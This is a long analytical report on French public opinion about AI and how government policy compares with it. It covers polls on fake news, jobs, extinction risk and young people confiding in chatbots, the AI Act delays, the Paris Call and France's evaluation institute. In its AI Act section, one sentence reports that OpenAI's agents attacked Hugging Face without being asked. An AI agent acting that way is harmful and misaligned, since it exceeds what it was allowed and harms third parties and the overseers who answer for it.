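The figures in the table aren't directly comparable, because they come from different years and different questions. It is also easier to call something "concerning" than to say that its dangers outweigh its opportunities. The table therefore doesn't show that the French care most about fake news and much less about their jobs.

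Even within a single poll, separate ratings do not show priorities, because respondents can call both fake news and privacy concerning. With scores of 85%, 84% and 84%, at least 53% of the 2023 respondents must have been concerned about all three dangers ($85+84+84-200=53$). The poll doesn't show which of the three worries that majority most. Anywhere from zero to 84% of respondents could rank copyright first.

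Far fewer people name AI as a threat to humanity when they have to choose from a list of dangers. In August 2025, YouGov asked people to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. In each country surveyed, between 9% and 16% included robots or AI, while 53% to 65% chose nuclear war. Thirteen months later, when Public First asked the French about AI on its own, more than six in ten saw at least a moderate risk that it would destroy humanity. The September warnings may account for some of the difference, but someone can also see a real risk from AI and still think three other causes are more likely.

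None of these polls asked French adults to rank the dangers of AI. The closest is Cluster17's February 2025 comparison of five fields, which did not include jobs or loss of control. News and information came out worst. The YouGov survey likewise found that in all nine countries, more people thought AI was having a bad effect than a good one on news and the media, on democracy, and on peace and security. Job security had the worst average score, but opinion ranged from very negative in Britain to slightly positive in Italy and Spain.

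The environment seems to have worried people less, at least in 2023. Lévy and colleagues found that 55% expected AI to have a positive effect on preventing and managing climate crises and on biodiversity, while 44% expected a negative one. But that question was about what AI might do for the climate, and people might answer differently about the electricity and water that data centres use, which have become much more visible since the government began promoting France as a place to build them.

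These results make it likely that most French people think of present harms before extinction, as Britons did in 2023. That gives ministers some support, but false news probably ranks above anything *Osez l'IA* deals with. The evidence is too indirect to say where loss of control would rank.

### Young people who confide in AI

Macron's most specific proposals in November 2026 were about children, a subject on which the government can cite a large French survey. The data-protection authority CNIL and the health insurance group VYV commissioned the survey, Ipsos bva's *L'impact des usages de l'IA sur la santé mentale des jeunes Européens* (2026). In January, Ipsos bva questioned 1,000 people aged 11 to 25 in France, along with 2,800 in Germany, Sweden and Ireland.

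In France, 86% used AI tools, and 48% used them to talk about intimate or personal matters. The survey included the GAD-7, a seven-question screening test for anxiety, and 28% scored high enough for a doctor to suspect generalised anxiety disorder. Of these, 68% confided in AI. The overall figure of 48% implies that about 40% of everyone else did. More of the anxious group found it easy to discuss their problems with AI (58%) than with friends (55%) or their parents (36%).

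This does not show that chatbots make young people anxious, since anxious people may be more likely to look for someone to talk to, and a chatbot is free and always available. Among respondents, 55% agreed that using AI could isolate them from others and 47% that it could weaken their well-being, but 51% agreed that it could help people feel better. When Ipsos bva asked them to weigh the risks of confiding in AI against the benefits, they split into three roughly equal groups.

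Respondents had more doubts about privacy. About half (49%) did not trust AI to keep others from using what they told it, and only 32% said they knew what happened to that information. Three quarters wanted to know more about it. The CNIL, as sponsor, has an obvious interest in this subject, but its wording would not easily lead many respondents to admit ignorance about something they did regularly.

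The survey is a good reason to test chatbots before children use them. It does not show that the French worry more about young people's mental health than about other dangers, because Ipsos bva did not ask respondents to compare them, and many respondents were too young to vote. The survey also did not cover parents, who may be more worried than their children.

### Does fear of extinction crowd out other fears?

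Since at least 2023, some researchers who study AI's effects on society have argued that talk of existential risk distracts politicians from dealing with biased software, surveillance and lost jobs. A similar argument could also apply to individuals. Psychologists who study attitudes to climate change have suggested that people have a *finite pool of worry*, so more concern about one danger leaves less for the others.

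If that were true of AI in France, the people who fear extinction and the people who fear for jobs should be largely different people. The published polls set limits on how different they can be. If shares $a$ and $b$ of the same population hold two worries, the share $s$ who hold both must satisfy

$$a+b-1 \le s \le \min(a,b).$$

In polls, 62% of the French see AI as a risk to jobs and 62.3% see at least a moderate risk of extinction, so between 24% and 62% must see both. If the two worries were unrelated, the overlap would be about 39%. An overlap as low as 24% is implausible, because everyone who sees no risk to jobs would have to fear extinction. For fake news (85%) and loss of control (75%), the overlap is at least 60%. These overlaps are approximate because they combine polls from different years and assume that opinion did not change much in between.

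They also leave the main question open, because the overlap could be 30%, which would fit the distraction claim, or 50%, which would count against it. Public First or OpinionWay could settle this by asking about jobs and extinction in the same questionnaire and publishing a cross-tabulation of the answers.

An experiment is a better test, since it can show whether raising one fear lowers another. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about an AI catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. Months of news coverage might affect people differently from a few headlines,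 and nobody has published a French version of the experiments. Still, there is no obvious reason French readers would react in the opposite way.

The other version of the claim is that concern about extinction crowds out other AI risks within institutions, which opinion polls can't test. Ministers have limited time and newspapers have limited front-page space, however many dangers the public can worry about at once. But France in autumn 2026 is a poor example of this, since the commitments at the Paris Peace Forum went further on children's AI tools than on frontier models.

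## Whether people worry because they do not know or use AI

If people fear AI mainly because it is unfamiliar, the government's adoption drive should also calm the public, and ministers have little reason to change course. The telecoms regulator Arcep, which publishes France's digital barometer with other public bodies, has come close to saying that familiarity reduces fear. In its February press release, *Digital Market Barometer* (2026), Arcep wrote that wariness was decreasing "as the tool becomes more ubiquitous". Hoibian, Brice Mansencal and colleagues (2026), who ran the survey at the research centre Crédoc, go further in *Baromètre du numérique, édition 2026* and attribute a rise in trust directly to the growth in use.

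Social scientists have long used the term *deficit model* for the idea that people distrust a technology because they know too little about it. Officials tend to like this idea because the remedy is more information and practice, which they can provide without changing policy. But people can use AI without understanding it. Someone can use ChatGPT every day, for example, without knowing how its maker tests a new model for danger. In the barometer, 48% of people used generative AI, about two in five felt competent with it, and only 11% felt very competent.

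### How fast use has spread

Crédoc questioned 4,145 people aged 12 and over in June 2025. The share using generative AI had risen from 20% in 2023 to 33% in 2024 and 48% in 2025, but some groups were far ahead of others:

| Group | Used generative AI, 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 12–17 | 18% | 59% |
| 18–24 | 59% | 85% |
| 25–39 | 38% | 73% |
| 40–59 | 15% | 48% |
| 60–69 | 8% | 33% |
| 70 and over | 4% | 15% |
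| Managers and professionals | 43% | 76% |
| Manual workers | 18% | 38% |

Later polls give higher figures. Ipsos bva's *IA & Politique* (2026) found in January 2026 that 68% had used a generative AI tool at some point, as had 97% of those aged 18 to 24. Elabe's poll in June found that 65% used AI tools. Xinhua reports that use was higher among respondents aged 18 to 34 (87%) than among those over 50 (54%), and higher in big cities (71%) than in rural areas (57%).

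These figures don't form a clean trend, because more people will always say they have ever used AI than say they use it now. The apparent fall from 68% to 65% is therefore meaningless. The barometer also reached people whom online polls miss, as Crédoc telephoned 601 adults with no fixed internet connection at home. It weighted the results by education and internet access. If unfamiliarity does cause fear, polls that leave out such adults will understate how worried the French are.

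### Trust rose, but by less than use would predict

Arcep's *Baromètre du numérique* (2026), a set of press slides, gives the wording of the trust question. People could say they trusted AI a lot, somewhat, not much or not at all, with no middle option. In June 2025, 46% chose one of the first two answers and 52% one of the last two. Trust had risen by four points in a year according to the slides and by five according to the full report, a difference that probably comes from rounding. Either increase is too large to be sampling error if the previous year's sample was of similar size.

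Users and non-users were far apart. Among users, 73% trusted AI, while among non-users 75% did not. If using AI were the whole reason for that difference, it would be possible to predict how much trust should have grown as use spread. Let $u$ be the share of people who use AI, $q_1$ the share of users who trust it and $q_0$ the share of non-users who do. Trust in the whole population is then

$$T = u\,q_1 + (1-u)\,q_0.$$

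For 2025, $T$ is 46%, $u$ is 48% and $q_1$ is 73%, so $q_0$ must be about 21%. (The few remaining non-users presumably gave no answer.) If $q_1$ and $q_0$ had been the same in 2024, when use was 33%, trust would have been about 38% that year. It would then have risen by about eight points by 2025, but it rose by four or five.

If using AI changes nobody's mind, and the people taking it up are those who already trusted it, the spread of use would not have raised trust at all. The actual rise lies between the two predictions, so use may have had a real but smaller effect. Trust may also have risen for another reason, such as better chatbots, or use may have had a strong effect that bad news partly cancelled. Two years of data can't separate these explanations.

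Trust in AI is also a vague measure. Among users who said they trusted it, 62% still checked its answers, only slightly below the 68% among wary users. A person may be happy to let a chatbot correct a letter and still think that much more powerful systems could escape control. The barometer included no questions about extinction or loss of control, so it provides very little evidence of opinion on either.

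Hoibian and colleagues report that users were more critical than non-users on one harm: 54% of users thought generative AI did more damage to the environment than an ordinary internet search, compared with 39% of non-users. Users are younger and better educated, and may have learned this from the news rather than from using AI. Still, if people worried simply because they were unfamiliar with AI, non-users should have been the more critical group.

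### Optimism and nervousness grew together

Ipsos has asked people in about thirty countries the same questions about AI since 2022. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation of data on AI, gives the worldwide averages:

| Share who agree | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I have a good understanding of what AI is | 64% | 67% | 67% | 68% |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 52% | 54% | 55% | 59% |
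| AI products make me nervous | 39% | 52% | 50% | 52% |

The list of countries surveyed changed over the years, so small changes in the results mean little. The 13-point jump in nervousness came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT appeared and many people tried such a tool for the first time. Nervousness has not fallen since, though many more people now use AI. Meanwhile, more people think that the benefits of AI outweigh the drawbacks.

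France followed the optimistic part of this pattern. The share of French people who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose by ten points between 2022 and 2025, one of the larger rises in Europe, though it remained lower than in much of Asia and Latin America. This rise supports the familiarity claim, but its timing fits the claim less well. The previous year's edition of the index had already reported a ten-point French rise between 2022 and 2024, so the share barely changed in the year to spring 2025, while use of generative AI in France rose by 15 points.

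Worldwide, answers about how much AI affects people's lives changed little in the next Ipsos survey. According to Ipsos (2026), 54% said AI products had profoundly changed their daily life in the past three to five years, compared with 53% in 2025, and 66% expected them to in the next three to five, compared with 67%.

French polls on other questions don't show worry disappearing either. Support for leaving AI free grew between Cluster17's two polls, as would be expected if familiarity reduced worry. But in June 2026, when roughly two thirds of the French used AI tools, a majority still told Elabe that AI was first and foremost a threat.

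The clearest evidence against the claim comes from workplaces. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* compares surveys in 17 countries from late 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, with later ones. The share of employees who said their organisation used AI rose from 34% to 71%, and the share who used it at work themselves rose from 54% to 67%. Over the same period, trust in AI fell, worry about it rose, and fewer people thought its benefits outweighed its risks. The researchers suggest that people who use AI more see its limits and possible harms as well as its benefits, which results in what they call "more considered trust".

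This explanation is plausible but unproven, since people also read more alarming news about AI in those years. The same objection applies to Hoibian and colleagues' explanation of rising French trust. In both cases, use and attitudes changed over the same period, and the researchers concluded that use had changed attitudes. But they disagreed about whether use raises or lowers trust, and it is unlikely that both are right as a general rule.

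### Do the heaviest users worry less?

Young adults use AI most, and on some questions they worry less. In Ifop's July 2026 poll for Le Laboratoire de la République (2026), 30% of those aged 18 to 24 saw AI above all as a risk to democracy, compared with 47% of those aged 65 and over. The youngest group probably had only about 100 people, but the 17-point gap is larger than the margin of error of around 11 points.

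Yet in the September poll, the youngest adults were also the most supportive of a pause. The two polls asked about different things, so their results don't conflict as much as they seem to. Ifop asked about an election campaign, and older people may doubt that they or their friends could spot a faked video. Public First asked about the most advanced AI systems, and people don't learn much about those by using AI for homework.

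In the four-country survey of 11- to 25-year-olds about confiding in AI, 80% did not fully trust the technology, though many of them may trust it for most purposes (CNIL, 2026). In France, most respondents used AI tools, but 85% wanted more information about AI, so using it had not made them feel well informed.

Managers also use AI more than manual workers and fear it less. In April 2023, Cluster17 found that 37% of manual workers saw AI only as a danger, compared with 13% of managers and professionals. According to the barometer's figures for that year, 82% of manual workers and 57% of managers did not use AI. Suppose that no users saw AI only as a danger, and that non-users in both groups were equally likely to see it that way. Then 45% of non-users would have to hold this view to produce the 37% among manual workers. The same rate among non-users would produce about 26% among managers,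 twice what Cluster17 found, so differences in use would explain only part of the gap.

So even if use had this impossibly strong effect, it could explain only about 11 points of the 24-point gap between managers and manual workers. The rest must come from other differences, such as education, income or the kind of job they stand to lose, and learning to use a chatbot would not change those.

Public First's poll supports the stronger conclusion that most French AI users see at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. In France, 62.3% of respondents saw such a risk, and only 22% never used AI. Even if all the non-users saw the risk, users who saw it would make up 40.3% of respondents, which is almost 52% of all users ($40.3/78$). The true share is probably higher, because some non-users must have answered "no risk" or "don't know". For example, if 80% of non-users saw the risk, then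 57% of users did too.

If every non-user started using AI and then answered as today's users do, the share seeing at least a moderate risk would fall by 11 points at most. It might fall further if occasional users became frequent ones, but nobody has published French figures on existential risk by frequency of use. The poll does show that people who have never tried AI don't account for most of the fear of extinction.

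The same calculation is much less useful with Elabe's results. About 35% of its respondents did not use AI, and 54% called AI a threat. If all the non-users called it a threat, only 29% of users would need to do the same to reach that 54%. Elabe's overall figures are therefore compatible with a very large difference between users and non-users.

### France compared with other countries

Comparisons between countries seem to give the strongest support for the claim that people worry about AI because they do not know or use it. Stanford's report includes a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG. In India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, more than 80% of employees regularly used AI at work, and trust was similarly high. In most of Europe and North America, about half of employees used it regularly, and between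 40% and 48% trusted it.

But India and France differ in many ways besides their use of chatbots. Employees may associate new technology with better jobs in a fast-growing economy and with losing their current job in a rich one. The surveys also reach different kinds of people. Respondents in Nigeria were more urban and better educated than the population, so they probably had more contact with AI than most Nigerians.

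Countries rank very differently by how much people have heard about AI. Pew Research Center found in 2025 that around half of adults in France, Germany, Japan and the United States had heard a lot about it, but only 14% in India and 12% in Kenya had. Lack of awareness therefore does not explain French anxiety about AI. Pew's finding also suggests that the Indian employees in the Melbourne survey were unusual among Indians, since more than 80% of them used AI regularly.

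Gallup's figures have a similar limitation. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that positive feelings about AI were more common than negative ones in 34 of 37 countries. In 25 countries, a majority of adults who were already aware of AI expected it to improve their daily lives. Excluding people who have never heard of AI is reasonable, since they have no opinion to report, but it means this result can't show whether learning about AI makes people more positive. Putois drew a much gloomier conclusion from FGS Global's seven-country poll.

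Comparisons among rich countries are fairer, and they count against the familiarity claim. In the Melbourne study, AI use at work increased most in Australia, Canada, the United States and Britain. YouGov found more negative views of AI in the same four English-speaking countries than in western Europe. Four countries are weak evidence, especially since they share a language and much of their news.

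The United States is the clearest example. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll published in March, found that Americans were using AI more and liking it less. A growing number thought it did more harm than good in their daily lives and in education. Seven in ten expected it to reduce the number of jobs, and members of Generation Z, who have grown up online, were the most pessimistic.

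French reserve about AI seems to be partly reserve about technology in general. Hoibian and colleagues cite a 2025 Eurobarometer survey in which 44% of the French expected AI to have a positive effect on daily life over the next twenty years, 11 points below the European average. The share who thought science and technology have a good influence on society was 73%, 10 points below the average. Only 46% believed that new inventions will always neutralise the harm done by earlier ones, compared with 61% of other Europeans. This last doubt is close to the argument about loss of control, and using a chatbot does not address it.

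The French still value expertise. In Ipsos' *Médecins, politiques, IA* (2026), a survey of 31 countries, 70% of French respondents rated doctors as trustworthy and 63% scientists, both well above the world average. Only 15% said the same of AI agents and 8% of politicians. In the Eurobarometer survey, 42% of the French said that governments should consult the public on science and technology and take its opinions seriously, compared with 32% across the EU. Lessons in how to use a technology may not satisfy people who want a say in how it develops.

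### Comfort with technology comes before AI

The large gap in trust between users and non-users remains the best evidence for the familiarity claim, but it could arise without anyone changing their mind, if people who already trust AI are more likely to use it. Hoibian and colleagues say that growing use has raised trust, then in the next paragraph that trust is crucial to explaining who uses AI. Both may be true if trusting people try AI and then trust it more. But if the gap comes mostly from trust leading people to use AI, pushing reluctant people to use it will raise their trust less than the gap suggests.

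Some people's views of AI clearly reflect an attitude to technology they already had. In a poll for Google, Toluna Harris (2025) appears to have found that 80% of people at ease with new technology thought the effects of digital technology were positive, compared with 44% of those who were not. The share varied little by age, from 61% to 67%. People who are comfortable with computers are likely to take up AI early and think well of it, and they would probably have thought well of it even without using it.

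People who never choose generative AI first for any of the tasks in the barometer gave mixed reasons: 30% said they did not trust its answers or what happens to their data, 28% said they were used to search engines, and 26% said they did not know how to use it well. Training could help the last group, but it would do less for someone who objects to giving personal data to an American company and may already understand the tool well.

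The barometer's data may allow a better test of whether using AI builds trust than the published one. Employers had imposed AI on 17% of users, and another 18% said that a search engine, messaging service or other platform they already used had imposed it. These people are less likely to have started using AI because they already trusted it. If they trust it nearly as much as people who chose to use it, and much more than non-users of the same age and occupation, that would be decent evidence that use itself builds trust. If their answers are closer to those of non-users, most of the gap in trust between users and non-users comes from who chooses to use AI. The comparison would be imperfect because employers impose AI more often on managers and in large companies, but Arcep publishes the barometer's data, so researchers could try it.

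The government could run an even better test through its training plan, where some courses will presumably have more applicants than places. If organisers filled those places by lottery, the applicants who got in would be similar on average to those who did not, so any later difference in their views would come from the training. Organisers should ask both groups how much they worry about their jobs, false news and losing control of the most powerful systems, since a course that makes people more confident with a chatbot may not change their other fears.

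## Where French policy departs from what the public says it wants

Some of the French government's decisions conflict with what people tell pollsters they want. The clearest example is the government's push to speed up AI in France and Europe, which very few people want. Macron has moved closer to the public on international cooperation since September 2026. Other policies are harder to compare with public opinion because ministers often support a measure in principle but delay it or leave out the part that would bind companies.

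### Accepting the AI Act, then delaying it

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, mostly regulated particular uses of AI. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament added duties for companies that build general-purpose models, which can write, code and answer questions on almost any subject. In November 2023, with negotiations nearly over, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against binding rules for these models. They preferred codes of conduct that initially carried no penalties, and argued that the danger came from how people used a model. Mistral had a commercial interest in lighter rules, and its adviser Cédric O campaigned publicly for them.

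The three governments' argument looked stronger in 2023 than it does now. In 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to, so rules about how customers use AI would not have prevented the attack.

France lost most of that argument. Under the December 2023 deal, companies that offer a general-purpose model must generally document how they built it. If training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations, the law presumes the model carries a "systemic risk", and the company must also test it for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. Macron complained within days that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced, but France voted for the final text in February 2024. The duties took effect in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine companies that break them.

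France had more success with the rules for high-risk systems. On 18 November 2025, at a digital sovereignty summit in Berlin, Le Hénanff said the AI Act came with "too many uncertainties". She added, "We simply cannot afford to hinder our companies' ability to innovate," as Armangau and Genovese (2025) reported in *France and Germany support simplification push for digital rules*. She wanted a 12-month freeze, according to CADE Project's *France joins Germany in calling for a one-year pause*.

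She got slightly more. The next day the Commission proposed a sixteen-month delay, from August 2026 to December 2027, for uses such as analysing CVs, marking school exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025)). The Council, where national governments vote, reached a provisional deal with the European Parliament on 7 May 2026 (Hogan Lovells' *EU legislators agree to delay for high-risk AI rules*). The resulting law, the Digital Omnibus, was in force by late July, just before the original deadline. Some high-risk systems, mostly AI built into products such as medical devices, now have until 2028 (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026)) instead of August 2027.

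Le Hénanff's two reasons would justify different policies. If companies are uncertain because the technical standards are late, it makes sense to delay until the standards are ready. But the United States and China may well still be ahead in December 2027, which by the same argument would justify another delay.

In the preamble to the draft that governments discussed in February 2026, the official explanation for delaying the rules on high-risk systems is that standards were late and national governments were slow to set up the bodies that enforce the law. In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Estonia asked the drafters to say what the implementation challenges were. Denmark supported the delay but objected to also postponing the official guidance on high-risk systems, and asked for it at least six months before the rules apply. Companies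 that want certainty need that guidance early, so postponing it does not help them much.

The same draft replaced companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI with a weaker provision, under which governments would encourage companies to do so. In a May 2025 Toluna Harris Interactive poll for Google and partners, 70% of the French wanted compulsory AI modules in workplace training (Gérard and colleagues). The draft thus departed from public opinion on AI training, an issue that is unrelated to extinction and that the French government itself promotes through *Osez l'IA*.

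### From the G7 to the Paris Call

France promised to seek a consensus on AI safety as chair of the G7, but it did not get one quickly. The leaders met at Evian in June 2026, and in November France was still working out what such a consensus might contain, by then with a wider group of countries and companies. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the "G7 Evian AI meeting" as only one of several efforts that laid the groundwork.

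The participants in the Paris Call said they agreed on the need for predictable regulation, quick results on transparency and incident reporting, and rigorous standards for evaluating models. Their first commitment was to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, "building on existing frameworks". Canada published the text as a joint declaration (Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026)), and so did the Netherlands, which is not in the G7 (Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026)).

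*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral also signed the declaration and promised mechanisms for shutting systems down. CeSIA replied that the text lacked means of enforcement. CeSIA has a point, because no court can fine a company for ignoring a declaration. Companies including Mistral had already made voluntary promises about frontier models at the Seoul summit in 2024, and the Paris Call cites these as part of its groundwork.

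The leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had already made a stronger proposal in September, calling for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The Paris Call mentions that appeal approvingly, but its own first commitment is to a shared method of testing. A shared method would be useful because governments can't enforce a test they haven't agreed on, but it also lets a government support testing without saying what should happen to a model that fails.

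### What France's evaluation institute can do

France created INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation and security, on 31 January 2025, ten days before the Paris summit. It brings together four existing bodies: ANSSI (the cybersecurity agency), Inria (the computer science institute), PEReN (a state team that analyses digital platforms) and LNE (the national testing laboratory). LNE has worked on measuring AI for more than 15 years and has carried out over 1,500 evaluations (LNE, 2025). It describes INESIA's purpose as national security and public trust, and calls that trust fundamental to the widespread adoption of AI, so even the country's main safety institution is partly a means to adoption.

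INESIA has no legal status of its own. The prime minister's security staff and the economy ministry steer it, and its members keep their own budgets and staff. It can test a model that a company hands over, but it cannot demand access or stop a release. The government does not appear to have published a budget or headcount for it.

The nearest figure is €13.5 million for an Inria research programme on the safety and reliability of AI systems (LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026)), about a fifteenth of the €200 million for *Osez l'IA*. In 2023, Britain gave £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI safety institute. Evaluation is much cheaper than building data centres, so equal spending would make no sense, but France's spending on it is still small for a country that wants to lead on common testing standards.

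### Five measures compared

| Matter | Best poll result | French position | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of development | 8% want to speed AI up in France and Europe; 42% want to slow it sharply or pause it (CeSIA) | Faster adoption and more investment | Conflict over acceleration; no clear majority for a pause |
| Binding rules | 65% chose strict regulation or a slowdown; 11% chose flexible rules (Gérard and colleagues) | Voted for the AI Act, then backed delaying its high-risk rules | Agreement on having a law; probable conflict over the delay |
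| Independent audits | Large majority for making them compulsory, no percentage published (CeSIA) | Supports independent assessments, but has not made them compulsory | Agreement on the aim only |
| International limits | Nearly 80% for banning uses and capabilities that threaten life or rights (CeSIA) | Wants an international organisation and common evaluations | Same direction, but France stops short of bans |
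| Liability | Large majority for making it heavier, no percentage published (CeSIA) | "Accountability" for developers | Cannot be compared |

The government's turn towards safety has not changed its policy on the pace of AI development. On 2 December 2026, barely three weeks after the Paris Call on safety, Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, chaired a technology summit in Paris (Élysée's *Sommet des Tech Creators* (2026)). The same day, the presidency published a second "Paris call", for European technological leadership and competitiveness, and announced EFAI, a public-private initiative for European research on sovereign AI, meaning AI that does not depend on foreign suppliers.

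OpinionWay asked about development in France and Europe, which these initiatives are meant to speed up, so the conflict is direct. A pause on frontier models is different because the companies that would have to stop are mostly American, and France cannot order them to. France could ask them to, but Macron has not. Since 48.3% favoured a pause in the September poll, he is not defying a majority.

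The gap between French policy and public opinion on binding rules is an inference. A large majority wants strict rules, and the government helped postpone some, but the published polls did not include a question on whether Europe should wait until the technical standards are ready. Some people who want strict rules might accept that delay, though they might be less willing if they knew that the rules cover software that can reject them for a job or a loan.

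France has come closest to the public on audits. In November 2026, Macron said participants in the Paris talks supported independent public assessments of advanced models, faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers (Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*). But the AI Act lets most providers of high-risk systems, including hiring software, check their own compliance. Compulsory outside checks would require new European rules or a French law.

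Macron's term "accountability" is too vague to compare with the poll on liability, because it could mean paying damages or just explaining to regulators what went wrong. In February 2025, the same week as the Paris summit, the European Commission announced that it would drop a proposed law that would have made it easier for victims of AI to sue. But whatever Macron meant, liability is becoming somewhat heavier in France, because a separate directive, agreed in 2024, makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective software even if they were not negligent. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law.

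### How naming a cost changes the answer

The nearly 80% who support international bans and the 42.6% who would let France fall behind for safer AI come from the same country and the same year. A simple model explains how both results can be right. Suppose that each person sees some benefit $b$ in a cautious measure and has some cost $c$ in mind while answering. The poll then records

$$S(c) = \Pr(b > c),$$

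the share of people for whom the benefit exceeds the cost. If the question does not mention a cost, $c$ is close to zero. A government has to decide with the real cost in mind, which may be anywhere on the scale.

| What people had to weigh against caution | Cautious answer | Other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (bans on the most dangerous AI, OpinionWay) | Nearly 80% | Not published |
| Slower AI development, or else less regulation (YouGov) | At least 55% | At most 20% |
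| Worse relations with Donald Trump (YouGov) | 53% | 17% |
| Slower innovation, or else balanced rules (Elabe) | 46% | 43% |
| France falling behind (POLITICO) | 42.6% | 40.2% |

Support falls steadily down the table, but the rows differ in measure, pollster and alternatives offered as well as in cost. To isolate the effect of cost, a pollster would have to split one sample at random and ask both halves the same question, mentioning the cost to only one half.

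The YouGov results in the table come from a 2026 research paper by English, Posthofen and colleagues, which covers almost 25,000 people in 12 Western countries and names no outside client. It also shows that some drawbacks hardly matter to people. YouGov asked whether the EU, or the respondent's own country if outside it, should enforce its rules on big technology companies even at the risk of irritating Trump. In Germany, 64% said yes, more than the 59% who wanted effective AI regulation even if it slowed development. In Romania, enforcement had less support (43%) than AI regulation (55%). English and colleagues point out that Trump's unpopularity probably explains some of the support for enforcement. People who dislike him may not see annoying him as a drawback.

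Naming a cost therefore lowers support only when people mind that cost. In France, 53% supported enforcement, well below Britain's 75% and about level with Italy. But only 17% of the French preferred a softer approach, and nearly a third chose neither. The poll gives a French minister little reason to fear a backlash at home over enforcing the rules against American companies.

### What Google's poll adds

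The poll for Google and partners offered something that few others did, a choice between four complete policies for the EU:

| Preferred EU policy | All | Regular AI users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put AI at the heart of public strategy, with massive investment and flexible rules | 11% | 29% | 3% |
| Make AI development important, with strict regulation to prevent abuses | 52% | 51% | 41% |
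| Treat AI as one tool among others, not an absolute priority | 24% | 16% | 28% |
| Try to slow AI down because of its risks | 13% | 3% | 28% |

In the Google poll, 13% wanted to slow AI down, compared with 42% in OpinionWay's poll a year later. Opinion may have changed in between, but the answer options probably account for much of the difference. People in the Google poll could choose both development and strict rules, so those with moderate worries did not need to choose a slowdown. OpinionWay's question, as CeSIA describes it, was only about speed.

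Both polls found similarly little support for the most pro-AI option. In Google's poll, 11% favoured massive investment and flexible rules, and in CeSIA's, 8% favoured acceleration. Google and CeSIA, which commissioned the polls, had opposite interests, and Google would presumably have liked a higher figure. Even among frequent AI users, only 29% chose massive investment with flexible rules, while 51% chose strict regulation.

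Google's poll can also make regulation look like the top priority or a minority one, depending on whether the other options are counted separately or together. Respondents chose up to three actions for the EU to prioritise as AI develops. Stronger regulation for ethical and secure AI came top, with 46% putting it among their three and 20% putting it first. But the list contained only one option about stronger regulation and six about building up European AI, such as investing in research, attracting experts and supporting start-ups. Together, those six were the first choice of 55%.

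International cooperation on AI got much less support in this ranking than in CeSIA's poll. Only 22% put it among their three priorities, and 6% put it first. The two results do not contradict each other, since cooperation is vaguer than a ban on dangerous capabilities. People can approve of international limits when asked about them, yet rarely choose international action over research money and training. The same poll asked at which level France should mainly regulate digital technology, and 41% chose the EU, 33% France and 26% the world. This fits the government's habit of leaving most AI rules to Brussels.

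### What the government can reply

Ministers can fairly say that they have not abandoned the AI Act. France voted for it, and the duties on the most powerful models, which matter most for loss of control, took effect before the Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules. Orrick notes that the Omnibus also bans new categories of AI and gives the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement. The new bans show that the package does not only serve companies. During the negotiations, Spain proposed a ban that Ireland described as covering systems that generate sexual images of children or intimate images of people without their consent.

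The claim that simplification leaves protection intact is harder to defend. According to the draft's preamble, the changes would be made "without reducing the level of protection" for health, safety and fundamental rights. That may eventually prove true, but a delay removes protection while it lasts. Someone rejected by a faulty hiring program in early 2027 will not have the safeguards the original timetable would have provided. Before the proposal came out, three large NGOs complained that the planned changes went "far beyond mere simplification", though they were also objecting to changes in privacy law.

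The government's strongest argument is that voters want growth too. In Google's poll, 73% agreed that AI was indispensable if France was to remain economically competitive. The statement they agreed with mentioned no drawback, but neither did the one behind the nearly 80% support for international bans, so anyone who discounts one figure should discount the other. The four-way choice is better evidence, and 63% chose one of the two policies that treat AI development as important. Most French people would therefore probably not want a government that simply tried to stop AI in France.

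But five in six of those people also chose strict regulation. The government can claim their support for building AI, provided it also delivers the rules. December 2027 will be a good test, because the high-risk rules are due to apply then and the standards should be ready. France will have a new president by then, who could ask for another delay.

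## Whether worry about AI decides votes or party programmes

French unease about AI has little effect on politics. The simplest explanation is that people care more about other issues, so someone who sincerely fears AI may still vote based on the price of petrol.

The monthly Ipsos bva barometer can't show whether worry about AI decides votes, because its list of concerns did not include AI in May, June or July 2026. Purchasing power came first every month, at 47% to 49%, and the future of pensions and health care came second, at around 40%. Epidemics came last, at 3% or 4%. Most of the other questions in July were about the popularity of the president, the prime minister and their possible successors. People also picked the best two ministers from a list of sixteen, which did not include the AI minister, Anne Le Hénanff.

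People afraid of losing their work to AI could have chosen unemployment instead, but just 11% of respondents chose it in May and 8% in July, when only epidemics ranked lower.

Priorities in the barometer can rise quickly. The share naming the environment rose from 20% in June to 32% in July, three times what sampling error could explain. There was no comparable rise for AI after the September warnings.

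### When voters can choose AI

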